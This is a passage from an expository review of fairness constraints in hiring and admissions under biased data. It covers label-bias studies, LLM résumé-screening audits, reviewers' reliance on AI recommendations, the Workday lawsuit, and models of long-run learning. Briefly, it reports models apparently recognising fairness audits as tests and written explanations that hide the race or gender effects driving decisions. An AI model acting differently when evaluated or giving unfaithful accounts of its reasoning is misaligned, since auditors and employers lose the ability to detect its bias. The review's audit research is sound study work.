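Demographic parity, the least reliable of the three when successes go missing, is the most robust here. The accuracy it loses to corruption is at most a constant multiple of what a program with no constraint would lose. Demographic parity ignores labels, so an adversary can distort it only by changing how many members of a group appear to be accepted. Equal opportunity depends on the group's successes, and there may be very few of them. If the rule accepts 95% of them, a handful of false records can make that look like 100%, and it may be easier for the program to accept all of the other group's successes too than to identify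 the false records. Under equalized odds, an adversary who controls a small group's records can make its applicants' outcomes look unpredictable, which forces the program to perform just as badly on the large group.

An organisation therefore has to decide what kind of error it suspects before choosing a constraint. Equal opportunity is the better choice if past evaluators overlooked successes roughly at random, but a few bad records can distort it more if the group is small.

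### Tests on real data

Sharma, Deshpande and Ratn (2023) tested Blum and Stangl's model on four real datasets and one synthetic one in *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias*. They trained standard fairness methods under 110 combinations of missing and mislabelled records, then checked the results on data without the added bias. Many methods became much less accurate and less fair as the bias increased, and plain logistic regression was often fairer. Two versions of reweighting remained stable, as did exponentiated gradient, a method that builds the constraint into training. The researchers set exponentiated gradient to enforce equalized odds, which in theory can't recover the best rule from mislabelled records. Its stability suggests that a method can be useful without recovering that rule exactly.

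In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) also found mislabelling to be a more serious problem than underrepresentation. They added bias to the training data of seven datasets and left the test data unchanged. In US census records used to predict high incomes, the gap between men's and women's true positive rates was 8 percentage points. Removing 80% of the women from the training data raised it to only 9 points, whereas labelling a fifth of the high-earning women as low earners raised it to 21. In six of eight comparisons, leaving a group out of training altogether produced a smaller gap than mislabelling a fifth of its successes, though several of the differences were tiny.

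The models had no fairness constraint, so these results measure the damage from skewed records but don't test whether a constraint can repair it. Ceccon and colleagues also removed people at random, which leaves the ratio of successes to failures roughly unchanged. In Blum and Stangl's theory, missing records mislead the program only when successes and failures go missing at different rates, so the theory would predict little harm from random removal.

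The damage was greatest where the other data in a record made group membership easy to infer. A model can't learn to reject a group it can't identify, which suggests hiding group membership. But in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) show how difficult that is. They took 1,112 real applications to a master's programme in public policy and treated the admissions officers' scores, which ran from 4 to 20, as correct. They then raised men's scores and lowered women's by random amounts that averaged up to 2.5 points, and trained a model on numerical summaries of the application texts.

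At the highest level of bias, the model's top fifth of applicants included almost no women, and that group's average correct score fell. The researchers removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs of gender, but a second model could still tell a random woman's application from a random man's 81% of the time.

They got better results by choosing the model's inputs. They and admissions staff drew up 396 measures, such as grades in particular courses and the strength of recommendations, and they had a language model score every application on them. A model trained on these measures selected more balanced and better-qualified groups than any other method they compared, at every level of bias. It could still learn the wrong weights, for example by giving too little weight to public service if women do more of it.

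Isley and colleagues argue against enforcing demographic parity because it could penalise the better-qualified group, but they didn't test it. Their added bias lowered women's scores by the same amount on average, so a representation constraint might have worked well too.

There is less recent evidence on constraints themselves. *Fair Bayesian Data Selection via Generalized Discrepancy Measures* (2025) compares several methods on photographs of faces, including two established fairness methods, FairBatch and FERM. At the higher of two levels of label bias, ordinary training was 77% accurate, FairBatch 72% and FERM 78%. Neither fairness method narrowed the gap in equalized odds or equal opportunity at that level. These figures are evidence about recovery only if the test labels are free of the added bias.

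All the experiments that show recovery rely on clean labels, which an organisation rarely has. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) found in simulations that a model trained on biased labels still looks well calibrated when compared with those labels. Equal opportunity is even harder to check if a firm knows outcomes only for the people it accepted. Everyone with a recorded success was accepted, so both groups have a measured true positive rate of 100%, and the measured gap is zero whatever the real one is, as *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out. To use the constraint, the firm would need to learn how some of the people it turned away would have performed.

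## Do automated hiring systems have the kind of bias a constraint can correct?

In most of the experiments described so far, the researchers added the bias themselves, so they knew which group it hurt, and they usually kept the ranking within that group intact. An employer using a real hiring system doesn't know which group the system hurts or whether it ranks that group's members accurately. A minimum for group B corrects bias only if the system marks down group B and still ranks its members roughly by merit. If the employer wants one rule for every vacancy, the system also has to mark down the same group across jobs.

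### Human evaluators

Researchers usually test for bias in hiring with a correspondence experiment, in which they send employers fictitious applications that differ only in the applicant's name. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment in Boston and Chicago, published in 2004, applications with White-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names (cited in Gao, Jiang and Yan, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, 2026).

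That figure gives a rough estimate of about 0.82 for θ if true scores follow a power law with δ = 1 and employers call everyone above a fixed bar, since the ratio of callback rates is then θ². With groups of equal size, the Rooney Rule improves a shortlist of two only when θ is below 0.54, so here it would lower expected quality. A proportional minimum in a large selection would still help.

Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies for *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022). Black-sounding names reduced the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points on average, but the gap varied widely between companies. Men and women did about equally well overall, because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. A minimum for women would have addressed a real bias only at the companies that favoured men.

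Wennerås and Wold (1997), the study behind Kleinberg and Raghavan's multiplicative penalty, found a much larger effect in applications for fellowships from the Swedish Medical Research Council. To get the same competence score as the average man, a woman needed a publication record about 2.5 times as strong, which corresponds to a θ of 0.4. But when Sandström and Hällsten (2008) repeated the analysis on later Swedish applications, women scored about 10% higher than comparable men.

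Psychologists also disagree about whether measures of unconscious bias predict what people do. The best-known measure, the implicit association test, times how quickly people sort words or pictures into paired categories. A 2009 meta-analysis by Greenwald and colleagues found that it modestly predicted discriminatory behaviour. Oswald and colleagues found weaker correlations in 2013 and concluded that the test predicted behaviour no better than asking people directly. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports a résumé-screening experiment in which scores on the test did not help explain whom people chose. The case for a minimum doesn't depend on this dispute, because a minimum can also correct deliberate bias.

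A more important gap in correspondence experiments is that they cannot show whether an employer ranks a group's stronger members above its weaker ones, because the applicants are equally qualified by design.

### Which group do the machines mark down?

The best-known early case involved bias against women. In 2018, Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned an experimental tool for rating résumés. Amazon had trained the tool on ten years of applications, most of them from men, and the tool marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in the name of a club. Even this bias did not affect all women equally, since it hurt those who mentioned such a club more than those who didn't.

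Employers can now use general-purpose language models to rank résumés. One method, retrieval, converts the job description and each résumé into lists of numbers called embeddings, then ranks the résumés by how closely their embeddings match the job's. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models on more than 500 résumés and 500 job descriptions from nine occupations. They added names to the résumés and compared which names appeared in the top 10% for each job. White names did significantly better in 85% of tests and Black names in 9%. Men's names did significantly better in 52% and women's in 11%.

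However, the White names were about 5.5 times as common in ordinary text as the Black names, because the researchers chose names to reflect the US population. When they used equally common names, Black names did better in 52% of tests and White names in 22%. Some of the apparent racial bias may therefore be a response to how common a name is.

The other method is to give a chat model a résumé and ask for a score or a decision. Gao and colleagues did this with 14 models and about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level US jobs. They asked each model whether to call back each applicant in 24,024 pairs, which were identical except that one applicant had a Black name and the other a White name. They ran a similar test for gender on 13 of the models. The table shows some of the gaps in callback rates, in percentage points.

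| Model | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear gap | −5.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | No clear gap | No clear gap |

None of the models released since 2024 significantly favoured White or male applicants. The evidence that earlier models differed comes only from GPT-3.5-turbo, but other audits also find that chat models tend to favour women. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cites Rozado's test of 22 models across 70 professions, in which nearly all the models favoured women. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, found a slight advantage for women and non-White candidates. They suspect this advantage comes from the later stages of training, when developers try to remove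 bias.

Some results don't fit this pattern. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested leading models on about 361,000 fictitious résumés. The models favoured women but put Black men at a disadvantage, according to the researchers' summary in VoxDev's *AI in hiring*. A minimum for Black applicants as a whole might then go mostly to Black women, as can happen with any overlapping groups. Results also depend on what the model is asked. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models were more likely to hire women but recommended lower pay for them.

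*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found bias against women and non-White candidates in an audit of six open-weight models. Stereotypically masculine wording in job advertisements lowered women's scores, and wording that hinted at exclusion lowered non-White candidates' scores. On a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (complete separation), the effect was about 0.31 for women and 0.65 to 0.76 for non-White candidates. The main cause appeared to be stating the candidate's group explicitly, which most name-based audits don't do.

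An employer who is wrong about the direction of the bias can make the selection worse. Suppose a model adds 10% to group B's scores, but the employer expects the opposite bias and reserves one place for group B on a shortlist of two. With equal groups and a power law with δ = 1, Kleinberg and Raghavan's formulas imply that the rule changes about a fifth of shortlists, and that the person it adds is worth 39% less, on average, than the person it removes. In a large selection, a proportional minimum for group B would usually have no effect, because the model already selects more than that share, and a higher minimum would add to the error.

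### Does the better candidate still come first?

Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, tested whether models can tell which of two candidates is better. They generated résumés that met the requirements of 186 real job descriptions, then added or removed one to three relevant qualifications, so the better candidate in each pair was known in advance. The models could choose either candidate or decline to choose.

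Most errors by most models were refusals to choose, but an employer with limited places would still have to choose. The last two columns below estimate how often the weaker candidate would end up ahead if the employer settled each refusal by tossing a coin. The estimates assume that each model's errors divide between refusals and wrong choices in the same proportion at every level of difficulty.

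| Model | Chose the better candidate, one qualification apart | Wrong order after coin toss, one apart | Wrong order after coin toss, three apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90% | 5% | Under 1% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 7% | Under 1% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 70% | 16% | 4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47% | 28% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 28% | 19% |

The best models thus almost always ranked candidates correctly when one was clearly better qualified, and stronger models have since come out. But the test was easier than real hiring because one candidate had all of the other's qualifications and more. On real résumés from an online forum, which the researchers altered in the same way, the share of correct choices fell by 9 percentage points on average.

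When one candidate was better, the models made mistakes at similar rates for every race and gender tested. This looks like noise that affects everyone, which a representation minimum doesn't fix. But if the model also marks down one group, the noise does little to weaken the case for a minimum, because that group's high scorers are still its best candidates on average.

The problem is more serious when a bias depends on something only some members of a group have. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added a college affiliation to anonymous résumés. Models favoured applicants connected with Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those connected with Georgetown or Emory. A Black applicant from Georgetown would not get that advantage. Names can have the same effect if models respond to how common a name is.

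*Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) tested nine embedding models and found that some clues to gender remained after explicit references were removed, as they did in Isley and colleagues' admissions data.

Suppose two members of group B have true scores *z*<sub>1</sub> and *z*<sub>2</sub>, and the system multiplies them by different factors, θ<sub>1</sub> and θ<sub>2</sub>. The better candidate, with score *z*<sub>1</sub>, stays ahead only if

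*z*<sub>1</sub> / *z*<sub>2</sub> > θ<sub>2</sub> / θ<sub>1</sub>

A candidate worth 9 with a bias factor of 0.7 scores 6.3. A candidate worth 8 with a factor of 0.9 scores 7.2, so a reserved place goes to the weaker candidate.

The effect on a large selection can be substantial. In one example, each group has 500 candidates with uniform true scores, and there are 100 places in total. Half of group B, chosen without regard to merit, has a factor of 0.5, and the other half has 0.9. The approximate results are as follows.

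| Rule | True total |
|---|---|
| No minimum | 92.6 |
| At least 33 from group B | 93.3 |
| At least 50 from group B | 92.5 |
| At least 25 from each half of group B | 95.0 |

The proportional minimum of 50 recovers none of the loss, because all the reserved places go to the half with the milder penalty. Even the best single minimum, 33, recovers less than a third of it. Separate minimums for the two halves recover all of it, but the employer would have to know what triggers the penalty and whom it affects.

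Some of these triggers have nothing to do with race or gender. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) found this preference regardless of the candidate's quality. A minimum based on race or gender can't correct it, because if the preference is strong enough, a place reserved for group B may go to the member who used a favored model.

### The same model with a different prompt

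Karvonen and Marks also tested whether telling a model not to discriminate works outside a simple experiment. In short prompts, their four anti-bias instructions kept the gaps close to zero. They then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, the gap in interview rates for one model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black candidates.

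Three leading commercial models developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when given the same details. The gaps disappeared when the researchers asked the models to explain their reasoning before deciding, but came back when they also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The largest gap averaged over the four instructions was about 12 points, though some combinations of model, details and instruction produced gaps of up to 15. The gaps consistently favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. None of the written explanations the researchers checked mentioned race or gender, so an employer could not have found the bias by reading them.

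Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found almost no bias in newer models. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, covering hiring, lending and medical triage, and varied the names on otherwise identical applications. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. In hiring, Black and White candidates' average positions in a ranking of four differed by less than 0.01, with a margin of error of about 0.05, while being listed first improved a candidate's average position by 0.11.

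The models might have detected that they were being tested. When the four applications differed only in the names, the models always ranked them equally, and when asked the purpose of the request, they usually described it as a test of fairness. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore based their ranking results on lists in which the applications also differed in quality, which made the purpose much harder to detect.

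The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Vohra and Ravikiran used newer models and short prompts without the company details that produced the gaps in Karvonen and Marks's experiment. An employer can't predict from either result how a different model will behave with the employer's own prompt.

The type of job also matters. When Castleman and colleagues made models choose between equally qualified candidates, the models generally selected White men least often, but the differences shrank or reversed for a sales job that required German. Language can also make a difference. *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (2026) found that switching between masculine and feminine wording moved candidates further in French, Spanish and German than in English or Dutch.

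An employer who can't predict the direction of the bias could, where the law allows it, set a proportional minimum for each group. With two groups, this determines each group's share of the selections and corrects a uniform markdown of either one, provided their true scores have the same distribution. The employer also needs reliable records of which group each applicant belongs to, and these may not exist. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) used data on real applicants from the hiring-software company pymetrics, in which 52% of gender entries and 60% of race entries were missing.

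A minimum on representation would probably improve the quality of the candidates selected only slightly. Suppose an employer interviews 500 of 1,000 candidates from two equally sized groups whose true scores are uniformly distributed. A uniform bias that creates a 3-percentage-point gap in interview rates lowers the total true score of those interviewed by only 0.03%, and a 12-point gap lowers it by 0.5%. Gaps of this size can still be unfair or unlawful, but they give an employer little reason to set a minimum for the sake of quality.

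Karvonen and Marks had more success changing the model itself. They identified patterns in its internal calculations that distinguish Black from White candidates and men from women, then set those patterns to a neutral midpoint. This reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every test and usually to less than 1. This method requires access to the model's internals, which customers of commercial models generally lack.

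### Do human reviewers correct the machine?

In one survey, 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said they didn't reject applicants without human review, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). This safeguard works only if reviewers notice and correct the software's mistakes.

Wilson and colleagues tested this with 528 people recruited online, across 1,526 hiring scenarios. In each, the participant had four minutes to choose three of five job candidates for interview. Two candidates were White, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four were equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified. Participants saw either no recommendations or simulated AI recommendations with different degrees of racial bias.

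Without recommendations, participants showed no significant racial preference. When the software recommended only the White candidates for a high-status job, about 90% of participants chose more White than non-White candidates. When it recommended only the non-White candidates, about 9% did. When the software was moderately biased, participants favoured each group about as often as it did. The recommendations influenced even people who considered them poor.

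The experiment probably exaggerates how readily a recruiter would accept a bad recommendation. The four main candidates were equally good, so participants lost nothing by following the software, and few had much hiring experience. The experiment also can't show whether reviewers would restore the right order within a group.

But the results do suggest that a minimum would work best when applied to the software's recommendations. In one version, the software recommended one White and one non-White candidate, as it would under a proportional minimum. Participants' choices were close to balanced, with 49% favouring White candidates for high-status jobs and 54% for low-status jobs. If reviewers tend to follow recommendations, the minimum should affect the final choice too.

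### Lawsuits and regulation

In the most important US case, *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He claims the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026). In June 2026 a federal judge allowed claims under California law to continue (Law360, *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*).

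The parties now dispute whether applicants can sue as a group. In May 2025 the court gave preliminary approval to a collective action for age discrimination, which more than 15,000 people have joined. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up the collective action and to reject separate classes for race, sex, age and disability, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) gives March 9, 2027 as the hearing date for the age claims.

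Workday says it made none of the hiring decisions. It also says that two companies built the three disputed features, trained them on different data and left each customer to configure them. If so, the direction and size of any bias could vary between employers, and a single minimum for all of Workday's customers would make little sense.

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. The audits compare selection or scoring rates by sex, race and ethnicity, and by combinations of these. They can show which group a tool selects less often, but not whether it ranks each group's members correctly. Mills reports that penalties can reach $1,500 a day per violation, and that a state audit in December 2025 criticised the city's enforcement. A Connecticut law in effect since October 2026 prevents employers from using AI as a defence against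 discrimination claims.

The European Union's AI Act classes recruitment software as high-risk, so providers will have to assess it before sale and monitor it afterwards. An amendment has postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act also requires human oversight, including the ability to override the system's output. Participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment could override the system's recommendations but mostly followed them.

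## What happens when a constraint stays in place for years?

The theory so far treats the bias as fixed, so a committee that underrates group B this year underrates it by the same amount next year, even after working with people it would otherwise have rejected. In practice, a minimum may change what selectors believe and how hard candidates try. These effects build up over time and matter for whether an organisation should ever drop the rule.

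### A panel that learns from the people it selects

Celis, Hays and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of the Rooney Rule on Implicit Bias*, extended Kleinberg and Raghavan's model by letting θ change from round to round. In each round the panel's θ is a random draw with an average of *a* / (*a* + *b*). Roughly, *a* stands for the panel's evidence that the two groups are equally good, and *b* for its evidence against. After making its selection, the panel learns the true total of the people it chose and updates *a*:

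new *a* = old *a* × (true total / observed total)

If everyone selected comes from group A, the two totals are equal and the panel learns nothing. If some come from group B, the true total is higher than the panel expected, so *a* rises and θ moves towards 1.

For the six candidates from the first example, suppose *a* and *b* both start at 2 and θ equals its average of 1/2.

| Minimum from group B | True total | Observed total | Ratio | Average θ in the next round |
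|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 24 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| One | 27 | 22.5 | 1.20 | 0.55 |
| Two | 26 | 18 | 1.44 | 0.59 |
| Three | 21 | 10.5 | 2.00 | 0.67 |

The panel learns most with a minimum of three, but that minimum also produces the worst selection. Learning is slower with a minimum of one, but it may be fast enough. If the same six people applied every year and θ always equalled its average, θ would reach 0.68 after five rounds. Once θ is above 2/3, the panel picks group B's best candidate without being required to, so the organisation could then drop the rule and the panel would keep learning.

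The paper's two theorems compare the speed of learning with and without a minimum. Let *p* be group B's share of the candidates and θ<sub>1</sub> the average θ at the start. With a minimum of ℓ out of *k* places, the average θ in round *t* is at least

(1 − (1 − θ<sub>1</sub>) / (1 + C × *tp* / (*k* − ℓ + 1))) × (1 − e<sup>−*tp*/16</sup>)

where C is a constant that depends on the starting values of *a* and *b*. The number of candidates doesn't appear. Without a minimum, if true scores are uniform and the pool is large enough, the average θ is at most

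θ<sub>1</sub> + C′ × *t* × ln *m* / *m*<sub>A</sub>

where C′ is another constant. The second term shrinks as the pool grows, because a large group A has plenty of people near the maximum score, and even a slightly biased panel then fills the shortlist without reaching group B. Going from 100 candidates to 1,000, with the same mix of groups, makes this limit on learning nearly seven times tighter.

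The paper's commentary describes the speed of learning as proportional to ℓ, but the speed the theorem guarantees grows more slowly than ℓ. On a shortlist of ten, raising the minimum from one to five raises the guaranteed speed by only two-thirds. The guarantee is also weak in early rounds. If half the candidates come from group B, the last factor alone keeps the guarantee below 0.55 after 25 rounds.

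A bigger limitation is that experience can never make the model's panel more biased. Since θ is never above 1 and the panel sees true totals without error, the people it selects from group B always do at least as well as it expected. A real panel might become more biased if its one reserved choice turned out badly. The researchers acknowledge that the model also leaves out panels that are openly prejudiced or that treat the constraint as a formality.

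### An experiment with coloured tiles

Celis and colleagues also ran an online experiment with 76 people. In each of 25 rounds, participants saw 50 red and 50 blue tiles and chose ten, earning more for tiles with higher true values. The displayed scores were slightly noisy, and those for blue tiles averaged only two-thirds of the true value. After each round, participants learned the true values of the tiles they had picked. About half the participants had to choose at least one blue tile.

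In the last 15 rounds, participants under the rule chose 4.0 blue tiles on average and the others chose 2.5. Someone who knew about the bias would have chosen about five. Excluding the one compulsory tile, the first group still chose 3.0, so the rule seems to have changed their judgement as well as their behaviour. But that half-tile difference is small compared with the spread in people's choices. The printed means and spreads imply a test statistic of 3 or 4, not the 8.2 in the paper. The main test also treats each person's repeated choices as independent, but the researchers report similar results from an analysis that allows for the repetition.

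Quality did not improve. Participants under the rule achieved 87% of what a person who knew about the bias could have achieved, and the others achieved 89%. Both groups would have done better by taking the ten highest displayed scores, which were all on red tiles and would have reached about 94%. Swapping the lowest-scoring of these for the top blue tile would have raised that to about 96%. The participants evidently made many other mistakes, so the experiment is better evidence about whom people choose than about how good their choices are.

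### Firms that learn only from the people they hire

A group can remain underrated even if nobody is prejudiced. *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2020) models a long series of firms that each hire one person. Every firm sees the candidates' records, such as exam results and references, and predicts their skill from how earlier hires with similar records turned out. Firms make separate predictions for each group, because the same record may indicate different levels of skill in different groups. In the main results the groups are identical, but the firms don't know that.

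If firms overrate a group, they hire from it, see the results and correct themselves, but if they underrate it, they stop hiring from it and get no new results that could correct the mistake. A few early hires who happen to perform badly can therefore hold a group back indefinitely.

How often this happens depends on how many rivals a candidate faces. Suppose records have a single score with an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, and each point adds one point of skill. After some bad luck, firms believe that a point adds only 0.2 for group B. They then predict a skill of 1.4 for a group B candidate who scores 7, higher than about 98% of people. Against a single rival from group A, the candidate gets the job if the rival scores below 1.4, which happens 21% of the time. Against ten rivals, all ten must score below 1.4, and the chance of that is less than one in five million.

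Komiyama and Noda prove that when each vacancy has one candidate from each group, firms hire enough people from the underrated group by accident to correct the error, and the total loss grows only with about the square root of the number of firms, *N*. When each vacancy has one candidate from group B and more than log<sub>2</sub> *N* from group A (ten is enough for 1,000 firms), there is a substantial chance that no firm hires anyone from group B after the initial sample, and the expected loss grows almost in proportion to *N*.

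An interview rule can break this cycle. In a second version of the model, each firm interviews two finalists and learns something about them that the records don't show. Without a rule, both finalists usually come from group A. If one must come from group B, that person sometimes interviews so well that the firm hires them despite the low prediction, and the result improves the next firm's estimate. If interviews reveal little, though, the firm almost always rejects the group B finalist because of the low prediction, and firms learn very slowly.

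### When to end the rule

In the same model, once firms judge both groups accurately, a compulsory interview can only replace a better finalist with a worse one, which is a reason not to keep the rule. In Komiyama and Noda's simulations, each vacancy attracts ten candidates from group A and two from group B. The second-best of the ten has an average score of about 5.0, and the better of the two about 4.1. That difference adds to the loss at every vacancy, so total loss under a permanent rule grows in proportion to the number of firms, as it does with no rule.

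In the simulations, the permanent rule lost more than having no rule. Dropping it after 100 of the 1,000 rounds did better than either and led to fairer hiring. Komiyama and Noda therefore favour temporary measures. They also propose subsidising firms to hire from a group the firms know little about, and ending the subsidy once there is enough data.

The case for ending a rule is much weaker for large selections. If the groups are equally good, a proportional minimum barely reduces the quality of a large selection made without bias, so an organisation that makes such selections can keep the minimum in case the bias returns.

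Ending a rule too early is also risky. Komiyama and Noda cite a laboratory experiment by Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2020), in which the effects of affirmative action soon faded if it ended before people had changed their beliefs. An employer would need to track recruiters' beliefs instead of setting an end date in advance, for example by checking whether recruiters now predict the performance of both groups equally well.

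### How candidates respond

Candidates may try less hard if they expect less from success. In *Strategic Costs of Perceived Bias in Fair Selection*, Celis, Huang and colleagues (2025) study a contest in which the selector judges everyone accurately and by the same standard. The groups differ only in how much they think a place is worth. For example, women may expect lower pay after graduation. Each candidate weighs that value against the effort of competing.

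In a large contest, everyone either makes just enough effort to get in or makes none. Suppose the groups are equal in size, 10% of candidates get in, and the value of a place is uniform between 0 and 1 for group A but only between 0 and 0.9 for group B. The effort needed to get in then settles at about 0.85. About 15% of group A think a place is worth that much effort, but only 5% of group B do. A 10% difference in how much people expect a place to be worth therefore produces a nearly threefold difference in selection rates. If the difference in expectations is 20% or more, nobody from group B tries.

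Separate selection rates for the two groups change this. In the example, the bar rises to 0.90 for group A and falls to 0.81 for group B. Group B's members now make more effort on average because they have a realistic chance of being selected. The formulas also imply that the average score of those selected rises slightly, from 0.853 to 0.855, so a proportional minimum raises measured quality here even though the scores are unbiased. But if group B's values reach only 0.5, the average falls from 0.80 to about 0.68. The minimum stops raising the average when group B's values are more than about 22% lower than group A's.

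Celis and colleagues fitted the model to data from the 2024 IIT entrance exam, in which 28.9% of men and 19.4% of women qualified. The model reproduces that gap if women value a place about 12% less than men do. This fit illustrates the model but does not test it, because worse schooling for women or a biased exam could produce the same gap.

An older model, from Coate and Loury's *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (1993), shows that a quota can instead weaken the incentive to train. An employer who believes that few members of group B are qualified may meet the quota by lowering the standard for them. If they can then get the job without training, fewer of them train, and the employer's belief proves correct. The two models are compatible because reserving places encourages effort from people who would otherwise have given up but discourages it from people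 who become almost certain to succeed.

### The cost shows before the benefit

An organisation may abandon a useful minimum because it reviews the results too soon. In *Markovian Search with Ex-Ante Constraints*, a simulated employer pays to interview candidates one at a time from a pool of 60, half from each group, and fills up to 20 places. The "short-term" and "long-term" results cover the same hires, not different years. The short-term results value these people at their biased scores, and the long-term results value them at their true scores, which an employer might learn only after working with them.

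The small loss from demographic parity mentioned earlier is short-term, and it stays below 6% at a bias factor of 0.7. In the long-term results, parity does at least as well as no constraint at every level of bias. The constrained employer's true total hardly changes as the bias worsens, while the unconstrained employer's falls rapidly.

When the bias is severe, strict parity can lead the employer to leave some places empty, because it would rather hire fewer people from both groups than hire people it rates very low. A quota somewhat below half avoids much of this waste.

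### Black head coaches since 2002

The NFL has the longest record of any organisation with such a rule. Bernstein's *The Rooney and Mansfield Rules* reports that teams hired 21 head coaches between 2000 and 2002, before the rule, and that only two of them were Black. The number of Black head coaches rose from two in 2002 to seven in 2006, but *Why the Mansfield Rule can't work* (2023) counts fewer than five in 2020. The American Economic Association concluded in 2021 that the racial imbalance was the same as when the rule began. In early 2026, teams filled ten vacancies without hiring a Black head coach.

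These counts can't show what would have happened without the rule, and studies that try to isolate its effect have produced conflicting results. DuBois (2015), in *The Impact of "Soft" Affirmative Action Policies on Minority Hiring in Executive Leadership*, compared head coaching vacancies with coaching jobs that the rule didn't cover. Minority candidates were about 20% more likely to fill a head coaching vacancy after the rule than before it. Solow, Solow and Walker (2011), in *Moving On Up*, studied promotion from coordinator, the level below head coach. They found no evidence that the rule had increased the number of minority head coaches. They also found no effect of race on promotion, which suggests that any barrier was at lower levels, where the original rule didn't apply.

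The numbers are too small to settle the matter. Black candidates got 2 of 21 jobs (10%) before the rule and 8 of 56 (14%) between 2015 and 2022, a difference that chance could easily produce. Those eight jobs are also hard to compare with Black candidates' one-third share of interviews, because the rule itself creates extra interviews. However, Farajollahzadeh and colleagues cite analyses in which race was the most statistically significant difference between the candidates teams hired and those they rejected.

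The coaches' results matter more to the argument from correction than their number does. Bernstein describes a study, commissioned by civil rights lawyers in 2002, that found Black coaches outperformed white ones on almost every objective measure. This would be expected if teams had held Black coaches to a higher standard. Madden and Ruther (2011), in *Has the NFL's Rooney Rule Efforts "Leveled the Field" for African American Head Coach Candidates?*, found that the difference in performance disappeared after the rule was introduced, which is consistent with the rule having corrected a biased standard. But the earlier comparison includes only a handful of Black coaches, and it uses averages, which can differ even when the standard is the same.

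There is also little evidence that policies modeled on the rule have worked. Farajollahzadeh and colleagues report that 56% of S&P 500 companies had a similar interview policy for senior jobs in 2023. The Mansfield Rule for law firms requires that at least 30% of the candidates they consider for leadership roles come from under-represented groups. Cecchi-Dimeglio (2022) found that certification under that rule had no noticeable effect on firms' diversity.

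### LinkedIn's search results

*Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems with Application to LinkedIn Talent Search* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes how LinkedIn applied a minimum to a ranking in its search tool for recruiters. For each search, the system calculates the proportions of men and women among all members who match the recruiter's criteria. It then reorders the results so that every prefix of the list roughly matches those proportions. At each position, if a group has fallen below its minimum, the system picks that group's highest-scoring remaining member. Otherwise, it picks the highest-scoring remaining member from the groups still below their maximums.

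In a randomised test, the number of searches with representative results nearly tripled. Business measures, such as how many messages recruiters sent and how many candidates accepted, did not change significantly. LinkedIn extended the system to all users of the tool.

The test found that the minimum did no measurable commercial harm, but it doesn't show that the candidates were better, because a reply to a recruiter's message is weak evidence of how someone would perform in the job. The design also leaves the pool of matching members unchanged, so it can't help women whom the search criteria wrongly exclude.

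Balancing a ranked list may not balance the choices people make from it. In *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* (2021), Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju asked people to choose workers for household tasks from rankings like those on an online marketplace. Fairer rankings generally helped women, but the benefit depended on the job because some participants kept their existing preferences.

### Gender quotas and the quality of politicians

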